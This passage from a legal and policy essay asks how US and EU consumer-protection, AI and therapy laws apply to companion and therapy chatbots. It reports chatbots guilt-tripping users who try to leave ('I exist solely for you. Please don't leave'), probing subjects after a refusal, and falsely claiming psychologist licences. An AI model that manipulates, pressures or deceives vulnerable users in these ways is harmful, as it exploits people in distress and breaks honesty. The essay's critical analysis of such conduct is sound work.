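Utah's privacy rules come closest to the use test for intrusive questions. If a chatbot asks about medication, the company can't sell the answer to an advertiser. But the chatbot can still ask when it doesn't need the answer, or ask again after the user refuses. The optional safety policy might discourage this, because it has to describe how the company "prioritizes user mental health and safety over engagement metrics or profit". A company that chose its prompts by next-day retention, as Slingshot did for Ash, would have to explain how that choice fits the policy. A company that never files a policy can still offer its chatbot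 in Utah and loses only the defence.

### Ash, Earkick and the apps that remain

Slingshot blocked access to Ash in Illinois. Shastri reports that people who download the app there see a message urging them to email their legislators. According to the message, "misguided legislation" has banned apps like Ash but left the unregulated chatbots it was meant to control free to cause harm. Slingshot has reportedly withdrawn Ash from the United Kingdom too, where general-purpose assistants likewise remain available.

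The company's argument is partly right, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. Many state laws don't cover general-purpose assistants, which their makers don't market for therapy. The Belgian survey described earlier suggests that these assistants may provide most of the emotional support people get from chatbots. A ban that removes Ash also removes its rule against probing after a user asks it to stop, and the Illinois Act doesn't require ChatGPT to adopt such a rule.

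Karin Andrea Stephan, chief executive of the mental health app Earkick, told Shastri that the Illinois law was "very muddy" and that the company had not limited access there. Earkick at first avoided calling its cartoon panda a therapist, then adopted the word after users put it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. By autumn 2025 it had dropped therapy terms again and changed "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" on its website. The new description may help the company claim the self-help exemption, but users could be having the same conversations as before.

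Supporters of the bans reject the idea that some AI therapy is better than none. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez compares AI therapy to treatment for stomach pain from someone who only pretends to have medical training. The comparison works well for the Instagram characters with invented licences, but less well for an app that openly says it isn't a therapist. The case for banning that app has to be based on the quality of its help.

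Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois regulator, told Shastri that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, and that AI can't truly replicate any of them. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills, answered the complaint about access by saying that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that it was wrong to use the shortage of professionals as a reason to offer a bot to people with serious problems. Shastri reports that regulators and supporters of the laws are open to changes.

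Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab developed Therabot, shares the concern about apps already on the market and thinks the field should move more cautiously. But he objects that Illinois gives developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. This criticism is stronger than Ash's because it would apply even if the state extended its ban to ChatGPT.

The effect on users depends on where they go after losing an app. Someone who finds a therapist or talks to a friend may be better off. Someone who switches to ChatGPT may not get worse help, since in the earlier tests small models trained for counselling often kept professional limits less well than general models. Illinois could learn more by asking former Ash users what they did next than by counting the apps that left.

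## What consumer-protection law says about pressure and deception

State therapy laws mostly apply to products that offer therapy or claim to, so a company can avoid many of them by describing its chatbot as something else. Consumer-protection law covers nearly any business that sells to the public, whether its chatbot is a therapy app, a companion or a general-purpose assistant. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests, and a practice that meets either one is illegal.

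### False statements by a chatbot

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency doesn't have to show that the practice actually misled anyone. If a product targets a particular group, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. One of its examples is a supposed cure marketed to the terminally ill, who may be especially likely to believe exaggerated claims. Users of an app sold to people in distress would presumably count as such a group too.

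A chatbot's claim to hold a psychologist's licence would probably meet the FTC's test for deception. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health matter to consumers, and even an opinion can be deceptive if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications. A notice that the character is fictional might not protect the company, because the FTC warns that routine disclaimers may not cure a misleading message. A false promise of secrecy is similar, and the BetterHelp order shows that the FTC will act on broken promises about health data. The company might argue that the claim came from a language model and not from the company, and the FTC's 1983 policy doesn't address that defence.

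Appeals to guilt are harder to fit into the deception test. "I'll be so lonely without you" is false if the software feels nothing, but many users know that and respond anyway. The suicide threat from a Character.AI companion frightened one young woman even though she knew it wasn't a person. A message can therefore pressure someone who believes nothing false, and the test doesn't cover that.

A chatbot can also be persistent without saying anything false, as when it keeps asking about the hospital after a user has refused to discuss it. A regulator would have a stronger case if the company had made promises about how the chatbot would behave. If an app's store page promised "You set the pace" and its chatbot regularly ignored refusals, the promise would be misleading even if the questions were not.

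### One plea to stay, tested for unfairness

Pressure that misleads nobody can still be unfair. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a practice is unfair if it causes a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994. Unethical conduct alone does not make a practice unfair. The 1980 statement mentions an older criterion for "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous" conduct, but the agency had never relied on it alone and promised not to do so in future.

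*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), an early version of the farewell audit, includes an example that can serve as a test case: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." A companion app sends this to a woman who has just typed that she is logging off.

The case is weakest on substantial injury. The FTC usually looks for lost money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". She has lost very little time. In the Harvard experiment, people who got a similar plea stayed about 26 seconds longer on average than those who got a neutral goodbye.

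Two footnotes to the 1980 statement help a little. One allows a small harm to count as substantial if it affects a large number of people. If an app answered a million goodbyes a day with this plea and each plea kept the user chatting for 26 more seconds, its users would spend about 7,200 extra hours a day on the app. But the FTC would first have to show that half a minute of extra chat is a harm at all, since people lose as much time to slow websites. The other footnote says that emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, and cites the ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors as a comparison. A user who repeatedly lost sleep because her companion begged her to stay would be closer to that example.

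Whether she could reasonably have avoided the injury is arguable. The company will point out that she can close the app. The agency's examples of coercion are more physical. In one case it cites, a dance studio's salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. In another, a company's servicemen took furnaces apart and would not reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services.

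However, the 1980 statement also covers sellers who take advantage of an obstacle to free choice, or who exert undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers. Her attachment to the companion could be such an obstacle, particularly if the app was sold as a remedy for loneliness. She also had no way to compare how apps respond to a goodbye before she downloaded one. This argument weakens with time, because someone who has received the same plea fifty times knows what to expect and could switch to another app. But switching means losing the companion, and she may be too attached to do that.

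The company would have most trouble with the last part of the test, which counts only the benefits of the specific practice. The comfort she gets from her companion in general doesn't count, because she would get the same comfort from one that answered "Sleep well". In the Harvard experiment, enjoyment explained none of the extra time. Some users do like a possessive character and would lose something under a rule against all such lines, but the company could offer that character to people who choose it. The agency also weighs the cost of any remedy. The wellness app Flourish kept its goodbyes polite, though the farewell audit doesn't show what doing so would cost another company.

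A single plea would therefore probably not be unfair under US law. The FTC would have a better case against an app that made such a plea every night, detected from its chats that the user was in distress, and followed the plea with an offer of a paid upgrade. Paying for the upgrade would be a financial injury, which a single plea does not cause. Some Replika reviewers described being shown such offers after sexual advances, though not at a goodbye.

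The FTC's past may also make it cautious. According to the agency's own history, its use of the unfairness power in the 1970s against perceived breaches of public policy alarmed Congress. It almost entirely avoided the power in the 1990s, then returned to it for practices that cause substantial injury.

### Europe's ban on aggressive practices

The European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means using a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without any threat of force. Authorities must consider the timing, nature and persistence of the practice, and whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough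 to impair the consumer's judgement.

A therapy-style chatbot can meet several of these conditions at once. If a woman has told it about her father's death and it uses her grief to keep her talking, both its persistence and its use of her misfortune count against the company. The directive doesn't require a substantial injury, which was the main element missing from the American case. But it does require a significant effect on her freedom to choose, and a single "Leaving already?" message would hardly qualify.

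The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are illegal whatever their effect. A salesperson may not ignore a request to leave someone's home. A business may not make persistent and unwanted sales approaches by phone, email or other remote media, or tell consumers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A companion chatbot that begs a user to subscribe so that it can go on existing is doing something similar to this last practice, although a court might not accept that software has a livelihood. The blacklist applies much more clearly to sales pitches than to a chatbot's pleas for company.

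When a chatbot pleads with a user to keep it company, the directive applies only if staying is a "transactional decision". It defines the term as a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product, or exercising a contractual right, which doesn't obviously include staying in a free chat for another minute. But in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the term also covers decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance goes further and includes the decision to continue using an online service, for example by scrolling through a feed.

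On that reading, staying in a chat after saying goodbye is also a transactional decision. This makes commercial sense, because an app can make money from a user who buys nothing. De Freitas and colleagues report that, at the time of the farewell audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras. But the Commission's guidance doesn't bind the courts, so a company could dispute this reading.

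### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, which would settle that point. The proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) of the proposal classes continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

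A new blacklist of ten manipulative designs would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. This could cover a chatbot that pleads again after a second goodbye, but probably not one that pleads once. Article 10 would also ban operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It is not yet clear whether a model-generated sentence counts as part of an interface or only as content displayed in one, and companies would have good reason to argue that it is only content.

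The proposal is less strict about addictive features. According to 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese press report on the draft, users could switch off AI features that simulate a relationship to encourage them to keep interacting. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that relying on an off switch leaves people to protect themselves, and worries that companies will use it as a defence against a charge of manipulation.

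Her objection is especially strong for goodbyes. Someone who types "I'm going to bed" has already told the company what they want, and shouldn't have to find a setting to repeat it.

ITIF (2026), an industry-friendly think tank, objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. The first point deserves some weight, given the trial in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. But a rule against pressing people to stay after they say goodbye doesn't depend on addiction, because it can be applied by looking only at the goodbye and the chatbot's reply.

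The treatment of vulnerability may also be a problem. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes the wording, which requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement could meet that standard, but ordinary loneliness might not, though it is probably the more common reason for talking to a companion chatbot.

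None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, still have to take positions. The rules would then apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

### Manipulation and disclosure under the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, with the same harm requirement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A companion chatbot that talked a depressed user out of seeing her doctor might be prohibited, but, as in the United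 States, it would be hard to act against one that made users feel guilty for leaving, because the harm is small.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the AI Act was not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, addresses them directly, but only for services that minors can use. It would require companion and general chatbots to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may appear only over time. Dependency is hard to test for, but a company can use the Harvard team's method to check in an afternoon how its chatbot responds to a goodbye.

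The AI Act also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that these transparency rules are now in effect. They help users who have mistaken the chatbot for a person, but do little for someone who knows it is AI and still feels guilty about leaving.

### Where "stop" already has legal force

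Three areas of US law require a business to stop when a consumer asks it to. The request alone triggers this duty, so nobody has to prove manipulation or measure the harm.

| Kind of request | What the business must do | A chatbot version |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automated calls or texts | Accept any reasonable wording, comply within ten business days, and send at most one confirmation without marketing | Accept the request in the user's own words, confirm once, and cancel notifications |
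| Stop contact about a debt | After a written request, make contact only to confirm that collection is ending or to give notice of a legal step | After "Don't message me again", send only notices the user needs, such as a warning about a data breach |
| Stop a subscription | Provide a simple way to end the charges | Let the user end the chat or the subscription without having to answer a plea first |

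The rules on automated calls and texts are the most detailed. Under the Federal Communications Commission's rule, in force since April 2025, a business can't require people to opt out by one method. "Stop" and "unsubscribe" always count, as does any other wording a reasonable person would understand as a refusal. If the person receives several kinds of message, the business may use its one confirmation message to ask which ones they mean. If they don't reply, it must treat the request as covering all automated calls and texts from that business that need consent. Similarly, a chatbot could respond to a vague "Drop it" by asking once what the user means and, if they don't answer, applying the request broadly.

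In January 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) delayed until 31 January 2027 part of its rule on withdrawing consent to calls and texts. That part would require a business that receives a "stop" in reply to one kind of message to stop unrelated messages as well. The rule probably doesn't cover notifications from an app on the user's phone. But the FCC confirmed in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices, so a companion chatbot that phones its users generally needs their consent, which they can withdraw.

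The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act lets people tell a debt collector in writing to stop contacting them. It applies mainly to firms that collect debts for others. The person still owes the debt, and the collector can still sue. The Act is a useful model for chatbot rules because it lists the exceptions that permit further contact. A chatbot rule could include an exception for danger to life and specify how many safety questions the chatbot may ask after a user tells it to stop. Without such a list, a company could describe almost any unwanted message as concern for the user.

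The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers, including those selling subscriptions to companion and therapy apps, to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The FTC tried to go further with a "click to cancel" rule that required cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs. The 2010 law remains in force, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

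Since July 2025, California law has let businesses show a discount or another reason to stay to customers who are cancelling online, but only if a cancel button remains visible beside it. A similar rule for chatbots would let an app make one honest offer when a user says goodbye, such as saving her list of sleep tips, as long as it made clear that she could leave without replying.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would make digital contracts easier to cancel, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that drafts also required companies to remind people when a free trial is about to end.

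These rules let people end contact or payments, but none of them covers a user who wants to stay in the conversation and drop one subject, like the woman who wants to discuss sleep but not the hospital. A phone company or debt collector never has to honor that kind of request. The evidence would be just as easy to collect, though, because a transcript records her request and the chatbot's next question, much as a phone records a "stop" and the text that follows it.

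### Complaints, a fine and demands for information

In January 2025, three organisations asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. According to Mills, their 67-page complaint alleged deceptive marketing, including fake testimonials, and designs that exploited users' vulnerabilities. They cited prompts to buy paid features as evidence of manipulation, not just aggressive pricing. This framing is sensible because testimonials and payments fit the legal tests better than hurt feelings do. The FTC doesn't have to act on a complaint, and Mills, writing 19 months later, reports no action on this one.

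In spring 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for inadequate age checks, for processing users' data without a sufficient legal basis, and for failing to explain clearly how it used the data. These are violations of data protection law, and none of the grounds Mills lists concerns what Replika wrote to people who refused its advances or tried to leave, although the fine is sometimes cited as a penalty for emotional manipulation.

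In September 2025 the FTC also ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies usually end in a public report, often after several years, but this one does not seem to have produced a report yet.

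The answers could show whether anyone chose to pressure users, which is the largest question the farewell audit left open. If a company's records showed that it had tested clingy goodbyes and kept them because people stayed longer, it would be hard to call them an accident of training. That evidence would matter more for setting a penalty than for the unfairness test, which concerns effects.

The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns possible consumer-protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the agency demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials and privacy policies could reveal broken promises about how a chatbot treats people who confide in it, but nothing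 public suggests that the FTC is looking at persistence or how chatbots handle goodbyes.

Curi also reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That suit is about deception, as are the strongest parts of the Replika complaint. Lawyers have reason to prefer deception claims because they can compare a company's statements with its conduct and don't have to show that pressure alone is an injury.

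### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

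New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The law doesn't limit the unprompted questions, so a companion can ask about the user's father every evening as long as it gives the required reminders that it isn't human.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines companion chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could include some general-purpose assistants. A company must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must publish its protocol for conversations about suicide. For users it knows to be minors, it must take steps against sexual content and remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a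 violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on what regulators prioritize.

An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. A Californian adult whose companion chatbot pleads with her to stay whenever she says goodbye therefore has no claim under SB 243 for the pleading alone, provided the company meets its other duties. A newer bill, SB 300, revives the idea. Mills describes it as including measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence. It passed a state Assembly committee in August 2026.

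## Which duties should apply: the therapist's, the trader's or both

A company that runs a therapy-style chatbot might owe its users the duties a therapist owes a client, the duties any trader owes a customer, or some of each. The choice matters most where current US law has few rules, such as when a chatbot keeps asking about the hospital after a user has asked it to stop.

### The argument for therapists' duties

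The case for holding these companies to therapists' duties has three premises:

1. Therapists have special duties because their clients are vulnerable and rely on them.
2. People who use chatbots for support are vulnerable and rely on them in the same way.
3. The company controls how its chatbot behaves.

The company therefore owes its users the same duties. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues come close to this view in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, where they call for ethical, educational and legal standards for chatbot counsellors that match the quality and rigour of human therapy.

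Vulnerability and reliance can't explain all of a therapist's duties. Unhappy people also confide in a barman and count on him, but nobody expects him to arrange cover when he goes on holiday. A therapist has more duties because she has agreed to take the client on, and because the state lets her do work that it forbids to others. But some of her duties start before any agreement. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code requires counsellors to respect the privacy of "prospective and current clients", so a counsellor shouldn't pry into the life of someone who has only phoned to ask about fees. This duty seems to depend on what a troubled person may reveal to someone they hope will help, while the duty to arrange cover depends on having taken them on as a client.

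Chatbot companies have enough control over their products to justify a duty to look for faults and fix them, though not a duty to guarantee that none will occur. They decide on the system prompt, the memory, the notifications and the tests they run before release. Companies can object that they don't control what their chatbots write, since users create many of the characters on Character.AI and even the best performer on MindEth-Bench sometimes gave way under pressure. But an employer doesn't choose each word its staff say to customers either, and it still has to train and supervise them.

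Two companies share this control when an app runs on a rented model, and each should answer for the part it can change.

### How users rely on a chatbot

*A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people rely on chatbots as they would on a therapist. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and had used language models for support. Eighteen used ChatGPT, sometimes alongside another assistant, and 16 sought support from a model at least once a day.

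Many of the interviewees were clearly vulnerable. One woman started talking to ChatGPT during a family conflict because she would have had to wait at least four months for professional help. But the researchers recruited people with diagnoses, so the interviews can't show how vulnerable the typical user is.

The participants relied on chatbots differently from how a client relies on a therapist. Five valued control over the pace and direction of the conversation. One liked typing because it gave him time to find the right words. Another said of ChatGPT, "If there's things that you don't want to discuss, it won't discuss it." Nine wanted a human for crises.

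A client relies on a therapist partly to judge when to press a subject, but these users relied on the chatbot to leave that decision to them. The man who liked ChatGPT's willingness to leave subjects alone also said that a therapist, unlike ChatGPT, can ask again when the time is right. The users' reliance supports a duty to heed refusals more than it supports a duty to challenge users as a therapist would.

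Purohit and Heuer interpret the users' sense of control as an illusion. They argue that a distressed person may steer the conversation somewhere unhelpful, while a therapist can use training and the client's behaviour to decide whether to stay on a topic. This is a good reason to doubt that user control always helps, but users who steer a conversation badly are still controlling it. The control would be an illusion if the chatbot agreed to drop a subject and then came back to it. The interviews can't show how often that happened, because they record what people remembered of their chats.

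The second premise is therefore only partly true. Some users are as vulnerable as therapy clients, but they may rely on a chatbot for different things, so the company may not owe them exactly the same duties.

### Therapists' codes applied to chatbots

The fullest attempt to judge chatbots by therapists' codes is the study by Iftikhar and colleagues, most of whom work at Brown University. From May 2023 to October 2024, they observed seven peer counsellors from an online support service who were trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors wrote system prompts that told general-purpose models to deliver CBT, then tried the prompted models on themselves in 110 sessions. The models were versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers based this part of the study on 60 group meetings in which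 the counsellors discussed what had gone wrong.

Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. To create these, the researchers gave a model public transcripts of real clients talking to human peer counsellors, cut off after something the client had said, and had it write the next reply. They sorted the comments from both groups into 41 categories and merged these into 15 risks.

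| Group | Risks | Basis in the professional literature |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the user's lived experience | Standard 2.04: base work on scientific and professional knowledge |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Lecturing at length; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; gaslighting, such as wrongly blaming users for their own distress | Standards 3.04 and 3.08: avoid harm and exploitation |
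| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion with a life of its own | Research on the bond between therapist and patient |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias | Standard 3.01: no unfair discrimination |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Worse results for users who can't spot bad advice; poor handling of crises; failure to recognise limits of competence; abandonment | Standard 2.01: stay within one's competence |

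The standards come from the American Psychological Association's ethics code. Deceptive empathy has the weakest link to the code, since Iftikhar and colleagues cite no numbered standard for it. The practitioners objected to any reply in which the model spoke as if it had feelings or experiences. A model that claims to have lost a loved one is stating a falsehood, but many users will take "I'm sorry to hear that" as ordinary politeness.

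One simulated client told a chatbot that days like this made them feel lonely and depressed. The chatbot apologised, replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need", and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted. A psychologist called the reply unethical because it rejected a client who already felt rejected, and wanted the chatbot to give a crisis number and explain its limits with some warmth.

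Iftikhar and colleagues report no count for any of the 15 risks, so their study doesn't show how common the violations are. The peer counsellors were also looking for faults so that they could improve their prompts. The headline of Brown University's press release, *New study* (2025), says that chatbots "systematically" violate ethics standards, which sounds like a rate the study didn't measure. Some of the evidence is thin. The finding of gender bias, for example, draws on a peer counsellor's report that sessions triggered warnings when the person who had done harm was a woman but not when it was a man.

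The study also doesn't measure harm. It involved no patients, and the clients in the transcripts were answering a human, so the transcripts can't show how anyone would react to the chatbot. A psychologist's comment that a reply could do more harm in a real setting was a prediction. The models are also at least two years old, and the researchers tested only prompted models, so the results may not apply to models with further training for counselling.

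The list of risks omits intrusive questions and persistence after a refusal, although both conflict with therapists' codes. The practitioners complained more about chatbots that offered solutions without asking enough questions, much as the therapists did in the comparison by Scholich and colleagues. Reviewers who look for bad therapy may not notice a well-phrased question that the client didn't want, and transcripts in which nobody asks to stop can't show how a chatbot would respond to such a request.

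### The argument for honest labels

The rival view is that companies need only describe their chatbots honestly and obey ordinary consumer law. It rests on these premises:

1. Adults may choose whatever help they like, provided they know what they are getting.
2. An honest label gives them that knowledge.
3. Consumer law deals with companies that lie to customers or treat them unfairly.

Character.AI's defence in Pennsylvania comes close to this view, since it relies on the company's notices that the characters are fictional. Critics of state bans, such as Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab developed Therabot, often want more than labels. Purohit and Heuer report that the people they interviewed generally preferred safeguards to bans, and that some wanted guidelines and clear routes to human help.

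The argument from personal choice has some merit. People can take their troubles to a priest or a self-help book without the state checking the advice. One interviewee told a disapproving counsellor that using AI was his own choice, and that he was still attending counselling and taking his medication. Therapists can reply that distress impairs judgement, which is one reason they must refuse some client requests. Even so, it seems harsh to take away the only support someone can get tonight because better support will be available in four months.

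But the same argument doesn't count against rules on how a chatbot behaves. A woman who chooses to discuss her sleep with a chatbot hasn't chosen to have it ignore her refusal to discuss the hospital.

Labels are also unlikely to give users enough information. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a Character.AI persona named THERAPIST that claimed to be a licensed counsellor, while small print at the bottom of the page instructed users to treat everything it said as fiction. The persona had taken part in more than 40 million conversations. Even if every user reads and believes a label such as "This is an AI and not a therapist", they cannot learn from it whether the chatbot will accept a refusal.

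Labels can also help companies avoid regulation. In Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn’t Be Your Therapist*, the psychologist Vaile Wright, who works on technology for the American Psychological Association, says that many apps deny in their fine print that they treat mental health conditions. They therefore count as wellness products and don't have to show the US Food and Drug Administration that they are safe or effective. Slides on the FDA's website describe the same division, in which the agency regulates chatbots that claim to "diagnose, treat or cure" a mental disorder. Two apps that hold the same conversations could therefore face different rules because of what they claim to do.

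Defenders of labelling could ask for better labels. Like the energy rating on a fridge, a label in an app store might show how often each app drops a subject when a user asks it to. This would require a scripted test like the one described earlier. Regulators could then use the results to set a minimum score with little extra work, so that users in distress wouldn't have to compare ratings.

Ordinary consumer law is poorly suited to small wrongs, because the US unfairness test requires a substantial injury and ignoring one refusal seldom causes it. Supporters of labels can best reply that legislators could add a stop rule like the one for automated calls, which binds traders without treating them as professionals. That would work, but supporters who propose it give up the claim that labels and existing law are enough. They would then accept the duty to heed a refusal and disagree only about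 where it comes from.

### Duties that follow what the system does

On the mixed view, a company's duties depend on what its system does and not on what the company calls it. The argument for it is:

1. A chatbot's conduct affects users in much the same way whatever the product is called.
2. Regulators can find out what a system is doing.
3. Therapists' duties are separable, so a company can owe some of them without owing all.

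The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) is the most prominent statement of a similar view. It covers general-purpose chatbots, wellness apps that use generative AI, and wellness apps without AI. The association asks policymakers to set evidence-based standards for each category "regardless of intent", because people use many of these products for purposes their makers never advertised.

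The association's proposals combine both kinds of duty. Some are familiar from consumer protection, such as a ban on selling health data collected in chats and limits on designs that deceive users or make them dependent. Others are closer to healthcare, such as having psychologists help design the safeguards and requiring independent audits of safety and effectiveness before the release of any model intended for wellness or mental health support. The association doesn't propose licensing chatbots as therapists. It advises people to use them, if at all, as a supplement to professional care, and wants the law to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

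One objection to the mixed view is that names affect users. Someone who believes she is talking to a psychologist will probably trust the advice more and disclose more. That is a reason to let a title add to a company's duties, but not to let the company remove duties by choosing a humbler name, such as Earkick's "chatbot for self care".

It can be hard to tell when a system is providing support, because a general-purpose assistant can go from a spreadsheet to a bereavement and back within ten minutes. If duties began when the conversation turned into "support", courts would have to decide when that happened, and companies would have a reason to monitor every user's mood. But many duties can depend on a single event in the transcript, such as a refusal, a goodbye or a request for a diagnosis. If a user asks to drop a subject and the chatbot raises it again, the transcript shows this, and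 nobody has to classify the whole conversation.

More expensive duties, such as independent audits, could depend on how many people use a product for support. Large developers can estimate this number, much as OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

Another objection is that applying only some of a therapist's duties would leave out the enforcement that makes them effective. Zainab Iftikhar, who led the Brown research, accepts in the university's press release that human therapists make the same mistakes, but points out that they answer to licensing boards and can be sued for malpractice. A company could adopt the more visible duties and gain a therapist's credibility while no one had the power to discipline it.

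Accountability can take other forms, though. Iftikhar and colleagues suggest regular audits, penalties and certification modelled on the approval of medical devices. They also suggest that a trained professional always monitor users' conversations for signs of distress. A small clinical app could manage this, as the Therabot trial did. It would be very hard for ChatGPT, and many people confide in a chatbot because no human is listening.

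Developers accept some of these duties but largely decide for themselves what they are. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned people against using ChatGPT as a therapist because of privacy concerns. That October, the company set up a council of eight experts to advise it on healthy interactions with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. The council's advice could improve the product, but unlike a licensing board, the council can't punish the company for ignoring it.

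OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announces a partnership with the association on AI use by young people. A notice at the top of the association's *Editorial Fellow* page names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of its Center for Behavioral Science and AI. The association's advisory came out nine months before OpenAI's announcement, and it criticizes the industry. But if the association later writes standards for these companies, readers will want to know who paid for the work.

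### Sorting the duties

If therapists' duties can be separated, someone has to decide which ones apply to chatbots. A duty can apply unchanged if a chatbot can follow it using only what is in the conversation. It has to be adapted if it depends on how the company runs the service. Some duties need a licensed person, because they require professional judgement, the power to act outside the conversation, or a licence the person can lose.

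| Therapist's duty | Does it transfer? | Version for a chatbot or its company |
|---|---|---|
| Heed a refusal | Directly | Drop what the user has refused, without asking why |
| Ask only what helps | Directly | Leave out questions whose answers wouldn't change the help |
| Get consent before changing role | Directly | Ask before turning sleep advice into grief counselling |
| Be truthful about qualifications | Directly | Never claim a licence or clinical experience |
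| Don't abandon a client | With changes | Give notice before closing the service, and tell a distressed user where else to turn |
| Keep confidences | With changes | Restrict who can see the chats, and make no promise of secrecy the company can't keep |
| Keep proper records | With changes | Store little, and let the user read and delete it |
| Diagnose and treat competently | Needs a licensed person | Explain what is known, and help the user reach someone qualified |
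| Act to protect a client in danger | Needs a licensed person | Urge the user to get help, and alert others only under a scheme the user has joined |
| Answer to a licensing board | Needs a licensed person | Make the company answer to a regulator and the courts |

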